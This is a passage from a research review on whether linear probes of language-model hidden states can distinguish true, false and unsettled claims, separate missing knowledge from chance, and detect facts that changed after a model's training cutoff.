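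They also apply conformal prediction, which uses separate labelled examples to turn scores into sets of plausible labels. The method guarantees that the set contains the right label at a chosen rate, say 90%, as long as new statements resemble those examples. One label in the set means a confident prediction, and several mean uncertainty. An empty set means that the statement is too unusual to classify and the probe may not apply to it, which a score of 0.5 can't indicate.

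The study covers 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. It uses three new datasets, each with affirmative and negated sentences:

| Dataset | True | False | Neither | Example of "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 2,768 | 2,732 | 1,752 | The city of Staakess is located in Marbate. |
| Medical indications | 2,961 | 2,942 | 1,000 | Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia. |
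| Word definitions | 2,520 | 2,480 | 3,500 | Kharter is not a synonym of a greging. |

For comparison, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also applied conformal prediction to ordinary two-way probes. They counted a statement as "neither" unless the resulting set contained exactly one of "true" and "false". The two-way probes still often confidently classified the invented statements as true or false. When asked directly, the models tended to overuse one answer. Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, for example, chose "false" too often.

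Three-way probes performed substantially better. sAwMIL also transferred best to datasets it had not been trained on. A simpler three-way classifier did about as well as sAwMIL on the last token, but got worse when applied to every token in the sentence. Much of the improvement on datasets the probes were trained on therefore seems to come simply from having a third class.

The linear probe's success on "neither" is good evidence that the hidden states of the invented statements differ from the others in some direction besides the one that separates true from false. A linear probe can separate one end of a line from the rest, but it can't pick out the middle. The probe would therefore have failed if the invented statements differed only by lying halfway between true and false.

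Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad add that the directions for "true" and "false" are not exact opposites. Their effective rank, a measure of how many independent dimensions the two directions span, is 1.93 out of a possible 2. This is weaker evidence, because each probe also had to reject the "neither" statements, and that requirement alone can keep the two directions from being exact opposites.

The researchers also tested whether models use the directions, by shifting the hidden state just before the end of a statement and comparing the effect on the correct ending with the effect on a random ending of the same length. Shifts along sAwMIL's "true" direction had a normalised effect of 0.44, compared with 0.16 for a mean-difference probe. They ran this test only with "true" directions, so it provides no evidence that a model relies on the "neither" signal when it answers.

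### Invented names and upcoming elections

The most important limit for forecasts is the choice of "neither" statements. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad invented the names in these statements because nobody outside the developers knows exactly what a model's training data leaves out. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026), which also uses invented names, describes such statements as intentionally unfamiliar claims, not as a direct test of absence from the training data.

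A claim about the 2028 election is unsettled for a reason unrelated to its vocabulary, since "Republican", "candidate" and "presidential election" are all common in the training text. A probe that detected only unfamiliar names would pick out Staakess, Alostat and "kharter", and would transfer from cities to medicines, but it would not detect that the election claim is unsettled.

Kazei cites independent evidence that models carry a signal for familiar names. Ferrando and colleagues (2025) found features in Gemma 2 that respond to known entities and suppress refusals. The third signal may be largely the absence of that recognition. If so, it would help identify some unknown facts but be of little use for unresolved events.

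Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested how much the choice of "neither" statements matters. They trained a linear probe to separate true statements from all others, then changed the definition of "true" and measured how far the boundary moved. *Epistemic Familiarity* uses the same approach. Its first probe treats false, invented, fictional and meaningless statements as "not true". A second probe moves one of these groups, such as the invented statements, into the "true" class. The paper measures instability by counting the actually true statements that the second probe no longer classifies as true. Stability was related to how familiar the content was, so different types of "neither" statements are not interchangeable.

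Fiction is in one respect more like a coming election than invented cities are, because the names are familiar and no real-world fact settles the claim. But texts about Frodo mostly agree on what happened, while texts about a coming election contain competing predictions. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest more natural examples for future work, including facts from after a model's cutoff.

### Dated news facts

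Huang and Kwon (2023) built a dataset of that type for *Does It Know?*. Temporally Measured Events, or TYMES, contains dated true and falsified facts from several years of news articles, so a researcher can select those from after a model's cutoff. The model could not have learned whether these are true, and a good probe should classify both the true and the falsified ones as uncertain. The same fact can fall after one model's cutoff and before another's, so TYMES also suits the transfer test across models. The paper also extended Contrast-Consistent Search with a third class, so that the probe classifies a statement as true, false or uncertain. Like the original, it learns without labels.

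Huang and Kwon report that discarding statements in the uncertain class made the remaining true-or-false predictions more accurate across a range of models and tasks. This shows that the class picks out unreliable predictions, but not why a model is uncertain. They present TYMES as a toy dataset and a proof of concept, and their main finding does not establish that models have a separate signal for post-cutoff facts.

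Nobody appears to have published a repeat on recent models. A repeat would need more recent news, because the original facts date from 2023 or earlier, before the cutoffs of current models. It would also need to add unresolved events. TYMES can separate known facts from post-cutoff events, but every fact in it concerns something that had already been reported.

### From settled facts to forecasts

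Without a direct test of truth probes on forecasts, the best evidence is how well they work on other kinds of new material. Ying and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B for five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe scored above 0.95 AUROC on its own kind and also worked well on the other four. The probes almost completely failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55, when the model changed its answer to please a user. They also failed when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest.

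A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one. The failed transfers therefore show only that a probe trained on narrow data may miss a general truth direction, not that the model lacks one. Likewise, a probe trained on city locations could fail on forecasts even if some other direction worked for both.

The model may not use the general direction, though. When Ying and colleagues steered the model along directions specific to one kind of truth, its confidence in correct answers increased relative to its confidence in wrong ones. Steering along the general direction slightly reduced performance.

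None of the five kinds of truth is a claim about the future, and forecasts differ from all five because the model has no stored answer to retrieve. Results from Poulis and colleagues suggest that this difference matters. On Llama-3.1-8B, they trained a probe on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", which a model can check by recalling two facts. On lists of five cities, where the model has to keep count, the probe's AUROC was 0.57, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the longer lists. Probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. Forecasting an election also requires combining several pieces of information, so it is probably more like these tasks than like recalling where Paris is.

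The wording of the prompt also has a large effect on the truth direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact, the truth direction became almost perpendicular to the one for the bare statement. Forecasting prompts usually ask for a probability and often include instructions or background, so a probe trained on bare statements may not work well on them even if the claim is similar.

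Researchers can use negation to check a probe's forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. The scores for "the Republican will win" and "the Republican will not win" should add up to about 1. On settled facts, a probe that Poulis and colleagues trained on affirmative sentences reversed true and false for negated ones in layers 4 to 10, and worked properly only from the middle layers. Bao and colleagues found that probes transferred to negated sentences on none of six topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a low bar, but the trend suggests that results from small models may understate what larger ones represent.

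A truth probe trained on settled facts therefore can't yet be trusted on forecasts, and a score of 0.7 for a claim about 2028 should not be read as a 70% chance. No published study appears to have tested a truth probe on future-tense or unresolved statements. A fairly easy first step would be to test one on future events whose outcomes are already known. We know, for example, that "A total solar eclipse will be visible from Sydney in July 2028" is true and that the same sentence about Oslo is false. If a probe trained on city locations separated many such pairs, the future tense alone would not prevent it from working. The researcher could then test statements about the 2028 election and the next roll of a die, and see whether their hidden states lie between those of the true and false eclipse claims or elsewhere.

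## Do models separate missing knowledge from chance?

Even if a truth probe gave sensible scores to claims about the 2028 election and the next die roll, two scores of 0.5 would show that the model is equally unsure of both, but not why. Researchers who study why a model is unsure have mostly worked with ordinary text. They test whether the hidden state at a given word can be used to distinguish cases where the model doesn't know the one right continuation from cases where many continuations are acceptable.

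### A larger model in place of the truth

Nobody has the true probabilities of the next word in running text, so Ahdritz and colleagues used a larger model as a substitute. If a small model is unsure what follows "Vänern is the largest lake in" and a larger one is almost certain of "Sweden", they count the small model's uncertainty as epistemic, because a better model could resolve it. If the larger model is also unsure, they count the uncertainty as roughly aleatoric. For their main experiment, they

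1. ran a small and a large model from the same family, such as LLaMA 7B and 65B, on Wikipedia articles created after the models' training data ended, so that neither could have memorised them;
2. kept the tokens for which the small model's entropy fell within a narrow band, such as 2 to 3 bits;
3. labelled a token epistemic if the large model's entropy was below about 0.2 and aleatoric if it was in the same band as the small model's, and dropped the tokens in between;
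4. trained a linear probe to predict the label from the small model's hidden state alone.

They then tested the probes on new Wikipedia articles and, without retraining, on other kinds of text. The scores are AUROC:

| Small and large model | Wikipedia | Stack Exchange | European Parliament | Computer code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B and 30B | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| LLaMA 7B and 65B | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
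| Pythia 1.4B and 12B | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.67 |

The probes use more than the small model's confidence. On the same Wikipedia tokens, the small model's entropy gave an AUROC of only 0.54 for the LLaMA pairs and 0.59 for Pythia. But Ahdritz and colleagues had made the task easier by dropping the intermediate tokens. When they included those tokens, accuracy for LLaMA 7B and 65B fell from about 85% to about 75%.

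The probes also work on code and parliamentary debates, so they probably don't rely only on phrases typical of Wikipedia. But they might be detecting places in a sentence that call for one specific item, rather than missing knowledge. When only the small model was unsure of a token, the token tended to be a date, a person's name or a technical term. A better-informed model is usually confident in such places, so a probe that detected them would often be right. But it would also respond to "The winner of the 2028 presidential election is", where the missing name depends on a future event.

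### Copying an answer from the prompt

Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't need a larger model to supply labels. They reasoned that a model lacking a fact should accept it from another document, while a model that expects many possible continuations should not change its prediction after seeing one of them. For each of the small model's most likely next tokens, they built a prompt containing the original text, that token, a marker for the start of a new document, and the original text again. If at least one of these prompts made the model much more certain about the next token, they classified its original uncertainty as epistemic.

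With LLaMA 7B as the small model, the copying test had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for entropy alone. The test depended heavily on the document marker. In a separate comparison, the AUROC fell to 0.56 without it. On Pythia models, the test scored 0.53 or 0.54, no better than entropy. It is therefore much weaker evidence than the probe.

A synthetic experiment shows more clearly that a model can learn the distinction. Ahdritz and colleagues trained a model with about 100 million parameters on questions made of zeros and ones. The first digit gave the question's type, the following digits identified the question, and the answer was a single digit. They drew the answer to each epistemic question at random once and kept it fixed, so the model could memorise it, but drew a new answer every time for aleatoric questions. Some training prompts contained an earlier copy of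 the question with its answer.

In the paper's examples, the trained model at first gave both answers about the same probability for both types of question. When the prompt included a copy of the question with an answer, the model raised that answer's probability if the question was epistemic, even when the answer was wrong, but kept its original probabilities if the question was aleatoric. So the model had learned to treat equal levels of uncertainty differently depending on their source. This is only a proof of concept, because the first digit marked the question's type and natural language has no such label.

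The copying test also doesn't separate settled events from unsettled ones, which limits its use for forecasts. If the prompt includes a news report that the Republican won in 2028, a sensible model would repeat that answer when asked again, because the election has only one result. The same is true of the Polish election, the Nebraska village and even a particular die roll that someone has reported. The aleatoric questions in the experiment are different because their answer changes each time, so copying can separate them from questions with a stable answer.

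### What the larger model's confidence depends on

The label in the main experiment depends on which larger model the researcher chooses. Suppose the training data for both the small model and the larger one ends in June 2024. Neither has learned who won the 2025 Polish election, so the small model's uncertainty about the winner is labeled aleatoric, like its uncertainty about the die roll. If the larger model's data instead runs to the end of 2025, it has probably learned who won, and the label changes to epistemic even though the small model is the same.

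In Ahdritz and colleagues' experiment, the models within each family shared training data, so the epistemic label mostly marks what a larger model learned from the same text. The Wikipedia articles were all newer than the training data, so anything in them that depended on recent events was probably unknown to both models and labeled aleatoric. The researchers acknowledge that the aleatoric class is a catch-all. It contains real chance, mixtures of chance and missing knowledge, and facts that neither model knows.

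The method can also err in the other direction. A larger model that has memorised a passage will be confident about every word in it, including words that nobody could have predicted. If last week's lottery numbers were in its training data, the method would label them as missing knowledge. Ahdritz and colleagues used text that the models had not seen to avoid this problem, but a proxy with a later cutoff would be more likely to have memorised the text.

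They also tried to make labels without a larger model, using facts from Wikidata, a public database. A question asking who wrote a book has one right answer, while a question asking for a book by a given author can have many. They couldn't produce a diverse enough set of prompts or get the models to respond as expected, so the larger model's labels still lack this independent check.

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, compared a probe like Ahdritz and colleagues' with an older approach, which measures how much separately trained models disagree. They estimated missing knowledge as the gap between a model's prediction and that of a fixed larger model, such as Qwen2.5-72B for the Qwen family. For the larger models they tested, disagreement predicted this gap better than entropy or the probe did. Disagreement accounted for a different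 share of the gap depending on which fixed larger model they used, so this comparison has the same weakness as the original labels.

Disagreement between models also doesn't reveal knowledge that they all lack, as Young's proof suggests. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that disagreement shrinks slowly as models grow, by roughly 17% to 37% for a tenfold increase in parameters, while the models' shared error shrinks faster. Disagreement should therefore reveal a growing share of the missing knowledge in larger models. But these trends are for text in general, not for events after the cutoff.

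### Separate directions for separate datasets

A model could also have several "unsure" signals instead of one. Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, looked for them with 16 sets of questions, including trivia, school science, mathematics and programming. For each set and each layer, they trained a linear probe to predict whether the model would answer correctly. In Llama-3.1-8B, most of the probes' directions were close to perpendicular to one another, and a probe trained on one set often performed near chance on another. The main exceptions were sets on related subjects. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, probes trained on any of three sets of mathematics problems worked on the other two.

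The failed transfers are stronger evidence than the angles. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular, and probes trained on limited data can differ a lot even when they pick up the same signal. The "types" of uncertainty in the title are types of question. Each probe learned to separate right from wrong answers, not to identify whether an error came from a forgotten fact, a missing event or chance. The study therefore makes a universal confidence signal less plausible, but it doesn't show that the signals correspond to causes of error.

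Probes for correctness may also add little to the confidence already visible in the output. Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025) tested this on multiple-choice questions in *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the chosen answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.809, compared with 0.811 for a probe on the hidden states. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 0.65 and 0.83. The hidden states of some models clearly contain more information about errors than their output probabilities do, but that information may only indicate how likely an error is, not why it would occur.

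Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Ambiguity*, studied one cause of uncertainty, vague medical questions. They took clear questions from three medical datasets and had a language model such as GPT-4o rewrite each one by leaving out details, making descriptions less specific or adding mild contradictions. They then trained a linear probe to separate the clear versions from the vague ones. On new questions from one of the datasets, the probe's AUROC was at least 0.989 for all four models tested. On a dataset not used in training, it ranged from 0.89 to 0.999.

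In one example, a user asked how to treat an itchy rash on one arm, and the question scored 0.82. The score fell to 0.39 when the user added that the rash had appeared the day before, after they used a new scented lotion. Liu and colleagues call this uncertainty aleatoric because the question as worded has several possible answers. But a user can remove it by adding a sentence, which nobody can do for the roll of a fair die. The claim about the 2028 election is clear, so a direction for vagueness would probably not pick it out.

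The near-perfect scores also call for some caution because the clear questions came from existing datasets and the vague ones from a language model, so the two groups differ in authorship as well as clarity. Liu and colleagues compared their probe with six other methods, but none was a classifier trained only on the wording. Kazei's experiments on refusals, described earlier, show how well such a classifier can do. The probe beat the other methods even when trained on 64 examples, which is consistent with either a strong internal signal or an obvious difference in the text.

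### U-Space and its four categories

*U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to reading the reason for uncertainty directly from hidden states. It uses four categories: ambiguity, conflicting evidence, incompleteness (missing information or knowledge) and general uncertainty (expressions of doubt that don't point to a particular cause).

No one labels any examples for this method. Braun and colleagues construct the directions from vocabulary:

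1. They take published lists of words that express uncertainty or certainty, keep those that are a single token, and assign each to one of the four categories.
2. For each word, they calculate which direction in the hidden states at a given layer makes the model more likely to write that word. The calculation uses the average effect that small changes at that layer have on the model's final layer.
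3. Within each category, they average the directions for the uncertain words and subtract the average for the certain words.
4. They adjust the four resulting directions to make them perpendicular to each other.

Before building the directions, the researchers checked whether models distinguish the categories. They compared hidden states for pairs of prompts that differed in one kind of uncertainty without naming it, then translated the differences into words. The difference for conflicting evidence promoted "controversial" and "contentious", while the one for incompleteness promoted "cannot" and "unable". These results are better evidence of separate categories than the angles between the final directions, because the researchers constructed those directions to be perpendicular.

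To predict errors, Braun and colleagues combined the strength of these signals at the end of the model's reasoning with its average token entropy into a score. They tested it on four sets of questions about facts, mathematics and academic subjects. Wrong answers tend to follow longer reasoning, and length alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.69, so they also tested the score among answers of similar length. There, its AUROC was 0.68 for Gemma 4, 0.71 for Qwen3.5 and 0.68 for Magistral 1.1, compared with 0.66, 0.69 and 0.64 for the best competing methods.

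These modest improvements show that the combined score helps predict mistakes, but not that the categories identify the right cause of uncertainty. Testing that would require questions whose cause of uncertainty is known. The token-by-token labels are hard to interpret. When Qwen3.5 answered a question about whether Hamlet was left-handed and loved Ophelia, the method labeled "specifies" as incompleteness in a sentence saying that Shakespeare never specifies it, which seems right. But it also labeled "play" as ambiguity and the final "her" as general uncertainty, for no obvious reason. The formula also gives every token a share of all four categories and caps each share at about 60%, so even a token with no uncertainty appears as a mixture.

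The steering experiments show that the directions affect the model's behaviour. Braun and colleagues added one category's direction at a time to the hidden states of a prompt, or to selected words in the model's reasoning. The model's responses then became more hesitant and less confident, even on simple questions. This is evidence of use, the fourth test set out at the beginning, but only for doubt in general. A direction built from words like "ambiguous" would likely produce more doubtful language. Linking the directions to specific causes of doubt would require that steering towards ambiguity produces requests to clarify the question, and that steering towards incompleteness produces attempts to find missing information.

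None of the four categories is specifically for events that haven't happened yet. The village, the Polish election and the American election would probably all count as incompleteness, because the model lacks the answer to each. A researcher could easily add a category with this method, using words such as "pending", "undecided" and "upcoming" for one end of a new direction and "final", "decided" and "concluded" for the other. They would need to test the direction on the 2028 eclipse, which is upcoming but predictable, to check whether it only tracks dates.

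### The dispute over epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

All this assumes that the two kinds of uncertainty are well defined, which Kirchhof and colleagues dispute. Their first example is a yes-or-no question, where θ is the probability that the answer is yes. A learner might believe that θ is either 0 or 1 without knowing which, or be sure that it is exactly 0.5. Both beliefs lead to a forecast of 50%.

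The four claims from the beginning show what is at stake. The beliefs in this table are invented, and disagreement is the mutual information between θ and the answer:

| Claim | Values of θ that the learner thinks equally likely | Forecast | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population of the Nebraska village | 0 or 1 | 50% | 1 bit |
| 2025 Polish election | 0 or 1 | 50% | 1 bit |
| 2028 American election | 0.3 or 0.7 | 50% | 0.12 bits |
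| Fair die | 0.5 only | 50% | 0 bits |

Researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement would say it is at its maximum for the first two claims. Those who define it by how many possibilities remain would say it is almost zero, because the learner has ruled out everything except 0 and 1. A third group measures how far a question is from the training data, which can't be determined from these numbers. Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that there is no single accepted concept of epistemic uncertainty.

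The choice of θ is also partly up to the researcher. Someone who accepts Ockham's view that claims about the future are already true or false could write "0 or 1" for the 2028 election too, and someone who treats the exact motion of the die as knowable could do the same for the die. Kirchhof and colleagues cite engineers who similarly concluded in 2009 that the two labels only express which uncertainties an analyst intends to reduce.

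The labels are even less stable in conversation. The answer to "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?" depends on the country, so the uncertainty is irreducible if a chatbot must answer from the question alone, but reducible if it can ask which country the user means. Kirchhof and colleagues also point to experiments in which standard estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty had rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999, so methods that report a number for each may be measuring the same thing. This correlation is less of a problem for Ahdritz and colleagues, who compared tokens with similar levels of uncertainty.

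Ravanbakhsh and colleagues offer the most precise defence. For a calibrated model, they show that average uncertainty splits exactly into two parts:

average H(q) = H(Y | X) + I(Y; X | q)

Here X is the text so far, Y is the next token and q is the model's prediction. H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about the next token that even an ideal predictor would have given the text. I(Y; X | q) is the information in the text about the next token that the model's prediction does not capture, which the paper identifies as epistemic uncertainty.

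Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 50% on each of a thousand yes-or-no questions about villages, and half the answers are yes. Its total uncertainty is 1 bit per question. Each question has a fixed answer, so H(Y | X) is 0 and the whole bit is epistemic, meaning it comes from missing knowledge. If the questions were instead whether each of a thousand fair die rolls will be even, the whole bit would be aleatoric, meaning it comes from chance. Assuming calibration seems reasonable for the pretrained models tested, since recalibrating 45 of them reduced their average loss by less than 0.34%.

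To use the equation, a researcher must still choose a collection of text. In articles from before June 2024, a sentence about the winner of the Polish election could continue in several ways, so the uncertainty is largely aleatoric. In articles from after the vote, the sentence has one correct continuation, so the uncertainty is largely epistemic. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the boundary between the two kinds moves with the setting, and this example supports that conclusion. The distinction remains usable if the researcher states the setting, including the cutoff date for available information.

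Kirchhof and colleagues agree that the terms are still useful, for example in choosing what data to train on, provided that researchers define them each time. Many researchers continue to use them. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with a fair coin, and *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) applies the usual split to each step of a model's reasoning.

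Others have proposed different categories. Dakhmouche and colleagues distinguish factual uncertainty, about whether a statement is true, from semantic uncertainty, about what a prompt means or how it might continue. In *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026), Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues distinguish ambiguous input, gaps in knowledge and randomness in how the model selects words. Each category suggests a remedy, such as asking for clarification or searching for information. They note that the three can overlap, since an ambiguous question also makes the choice of words more random.

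Their measure of knowledge gaps did not work well, however. They fine-tuned five versions of the same model, each with a small set of add-on weights, and measured how much the answers differed. On trivia questions, this disagreement predicted errors with an AUROC of about 0.50 for both models tested, while rephrasing the question gave 0.71 and 0.76. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that models sharing most of their training disagree much less than independently trained ones, and that add-on weights of this kind reduce disagreement further. The poor result may therefore be due more to the measure than to treating knowledge gaps as a separate category.

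The new categories are more practical for chatbots, but they don't cover future events well. Taparia and colleagues count outdated information as a knowledge gap, so the Polish election falls in the same category as the village. The 2028 election doesn't fit naturally into any of their categories, because the question is clear, no search can find the result, and the uncertainty doesn't come from how the model selects words.

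### Predictions for future events

The two explanations of Ahdritz and colleagues' probe predict different results for elections. If the probe detects what a larger model with the same training data would know, it should classify both elections as aleatoric, like the die. It should classify the village as epistemic if the larger model knows its population. If the probe instead detects places in a text that call for a specific item, it should classify the winner's name as epistemic for both elections. Neither explanation gives a reason to expect the probe to separate the Polish election from the American one.

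No published study appears to have run this probe on claims about the future, although the experiment would be fairly simple. If the probe distinguishes missing knowledge from chance, it should give an epistemic reading when a small model can't state the time of the 2028 eclipse, and an aleatoric reading for an unrecorded die roll from 1950. If it mainly detects whether an event is in the future, it would give the opposite readings.

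*Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) used this kind of control in a study of behaviour, to test whether a model fine-tuned to decline unknowable questions was simply declining everything in the future tense. The model answered 46 of 48 answerable questions about the future and declined all 54 unknowable questions about the present, so it was not relying on tense alone. A similar set of questions could show whether hidden states also differ between answerable and unknowable questions, regardless of tense, before any such fine-tuning.

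Even a successful result would not separate the Polish election from the American one. These methods are also used mainly on cases where a model is already unsure, so they could easily miss a confident answer that has become outdated since the model's training data ended.

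## A probe for facts that changed after training

A model whose training text ends in June 2024 has no information about who won Poland's 2025 presidential election. But it may well have learned that President Andrzej Duda was in his second and last term under the constitution, and that the term would end in August 2025. A person who had read the same text could infer that Duda would not be president in 2026 without knowing who would succeed him. The model's hidden states could therefore contain a signal that an answer is out of date, even though the change happened after the training text ends.

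Elbadry and colleagues have probably come closest to testing whether models internally mark events after their training cutoff. They trained linear probes on hidden states to look for such a signal. A model's hidden states depend only on its training and the prompt, so if a probe can predict later changes from them, earlier text may have made the changes foreseeable, or text from after the stated cutoff may have got into the training data. The probe may also have learned a pattern in the questions and labels that has little to do with what the model knows.

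### The questions and the probe

Drift is a change in the correct answer to a question since a model's training cutoff. Elbadry and colleagues used dated timelines from Wikidata to write 3,511 questions covering 1,342 facts about who heads a government, coaches a team, chairs an organisation or owns something. Each question specifies a year, as in "Who governs Pennsylvania in 2024?"

According to the paper's appendix, a question has drifted for a model if the main holder of the post in the year asked about took office after the model's cutoff. Josh Shapiro became governor of Pennsylvania in January 2023. A question whose answer is Shapiro has drifted for Llama-2-7B (cutoff September 2022) but not for Llama-3.1-8B (cutoff December 2023).

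The researchers also sorted the models' answers into five main categories. The answers in this table are invented, but the dates are real:

| Category | Model | Answer to the Pennsylvania question | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | Llama-3.1 | Josh Shapiro | He took office before the cutoff, and the answer is right |
| Anachronism | Llama-3.1 | Tom Wolf | He left office before the cutoff, and the right answer has not changed since |
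| Stale recall | Llama-2 | Tom Corbett | He left office in 2015, and the right answer has also changed since the cutoff |
| Obsolete-current | Llama-2 | Tom Wolf | He was in office at the cutoff but has since been replaced |
| Confabulation | Llama-2 | A made-up name | Nobody of that name has held the post |

The most natural outdated answer, the person in office at the cutoff, counts as obsolete-current, not stale recall. Both types were rare in the newer models. Qwen-2.5-7B gave 18 stale-recall and 19 obsolete-current answers to the 3,511 questions.

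The drift label depends only on the timeline, the year in the question and the cutoff, not on the model's answer. Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-2B all have a stated cutoff of June 2024, so they have the same labels even though they have learned different facts.

For each of the six models, which have about 2 to 9 billion parameters, the researchers trained a linear probe to predict the label from the hidden state at one layer. A penalty during training pushed many of the probe's weights to zero. The researchers held out a fifth of the facts for testing and kept all questions about a fact on the same side of the split, so the probe could not train on Pennsylvania in 2024 and then be tested on Pennsylvania in 2025. They chose the layer using only the training facts.

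On questions about all years, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.942 to 0.975. But a question about 2015 can't have drifted for any of these models, because whoever held the post that year took office long before September 2022. A probe could therefore score well using only the year. When Elbadry and colleagues tested only questions about years after each model's cutoff, AUROC fell to between 0.80 and 0.93, with an average of 0.87. These lower figures are a better measure of how well the probes detect drift.

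Answers for later years are still more likely to have changed than answers for earlier ones, so the year could help the probes somewhat. To check this, the researchers kept the probes fixed and removed temporal markers from the prompts. Average AUROC across the five models tested fell only from 0.919 to 0.881. Rewording the questions or corrupting some of their characters changed the AUROC of individual models by at most 0.063. The probes therefore don't depend mainly on date words or on one phrasing. Without the date words, the prompt contains little besides the post itself, so the probes seem to have learned largely which posts are likely to have a new holder.

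### Comparison with confidence

On the same post-cutoff questions, existing methods reached an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.56. These methods included token entropy, agreement among sampled answers, and two of the truth probes described earlier (Azaria and Mitchell's classifier and Contrast-Consistent Search).

The new probe's lead is large, but the comparison is uneven. The probe was trained on the same label used to score it, while the older methods are designed to detect wrong or uncertain answers. When Elbadry and colleagues trained a classifier like Azaria and Mitchell's on drift labels, its average AUROC rose from 0.53 to about 0.81. Most of the new probe's advantage therefore comes from training on drift labels rather than from its design.

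The models also did badly on questions whose answers had not changed. Only 261 of Qwen-2.5-7B's 3,511 answers and 538 of Llama-3.1-8B's were stable-correct. If a model gets most questions wrong in both the stable and changed groups, its confidence can't separate the groups well, even if it tracks errors closely.

Confidence differs somewhat between the answer categories, with an average entropy of 1.12 for stable-correct answers, 1.99 for stale recall and 2.93 for confabulation. But the ranges overlap, and 31% of stale-recall answers were more confident than the median stable-correct one. A user who checked only low-confidence answers would miss many outdated ones.

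### Evidence for a separate direction

Elbadry and colleagues go further and argue that models encode drift separately from correctness and uncertainty. They trained a probe for each property and measured the cosine of the angle between the probes' directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The cosine was 0.01 to 0.08 between drift and correctness, and at most 0.02 in absolute value between drift and uncertainty.

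As with Cohen and colleagues' probes, chance alone would make the directions nearly perpendicular, so these figures are less impressive than they look. In Llama-2-7B, whose hidden states have 4,096 entries, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016.

Perpendicular directions can carry the same information. Suppose a model stored the same number in two entries of its hidden state. A probe that read only the first entry would be perpendicular to one that read only the second, but their scores would always be identical.

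In a real example from the study, the probes for correctness and uncertainty were also nearly perpendicular, with cosines of 0.05 to 0.15, although the two properties are clearly related. The researchers also calculated simpler directions from the difference between average hidden states, for example between correct and incorrect answers. These directions were strongly opposed for correctness and uncertainty, with cosines of −0.37 to −0.92, and overlapped for drift and uncertainty, with cosines of 0.09 to 0.60.

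Elbadry and colleagues attribute the overlap to features such as unfamiliar names, which shift several averages at once and which a trained probe learns to ignore. This is plausible, but it means that the near-perpendicular angles partly reflect how the probes were trained, and that hidden states for drifted questions shift towards uncertainty on average.

In another test, the researchers trained a classifier for uncertainty, deleted its direction from the hidden states, and repeated this until they had deleted ten directions. They then retrained the drift probe on what was left. Its AUROC changed by at most 0.007, and by less than 0.013 when they deleted ten directions for correctness instead.

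This procedure leaves more than 99% of the dimensions untouched, and the retrained probe can use another copy of the same signal. The procedure also seems insensitive, because the largest change was only 0.020 even for correctness and uncertainty, which are known to be related.

The correlations between scores are better evidence, because they compare the probes' outputs on the same questions. Correctness and uncertainty scores had correlations of −0.13 to −0.40, and the correlations involving drift were considerably weaker. So the drift probe probably isn't just measuring confidence.

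Many ordinary properties of a question would also pass these tests, including the sport in a question about a coach and how likely the answer is to change. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) used 4,757 questions that linguists had labelled as stable or changeable. The labels correlated only weakly with models' token entropy, at 0.17 to 0.35. A small classifier given only the text of the question predicted them well, with an average F1 score of 0.906 across seven languages, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gave 0.637. A signal can therefore be largely independent of a model's confidence and still come from the wording of the question.

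### Predicting change from past turnover

The simplest rival to the drift probe uses no hidden states at all. If a post has often changed hands, it has probably changed hands again. Elbadry and colleagues turned this into a score,

s = 1 − exp[−ρ(t_q − τ)]

where τ is the cutoff, t_q is the date in the question and ρ is the number of changes per year before the cutoff. The formula gives the chance of at least one change if changes occur at random at the constant rate ρ.

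Pennsylvania had three changes of governor in the 20 years to September 2022, so ρ is 0.15 per year. For Llama-2-7B and a question about January 2024, the gap is 1.33 years and the score is 1 − exp(−0.2), or 0.18. The table compares it with three invented cases over the same 20 years:

| Post | Changes in 20 years | Score for January 2024 | Score for January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coach of a football club | 8 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
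| Governor of Pennsylvania | 3 | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| Owner of a company sold once | 1 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Owner of a company never sold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The formula can't rank posts with no recorded change, because they all get a score of 0. Elbadry and colleagues therefore compared it with the probe on the 92% of questions about posts with at least one earlier change. The formula's average AUROC was 0.709, better than any of the confidence methods, and the probe's was 0.905.

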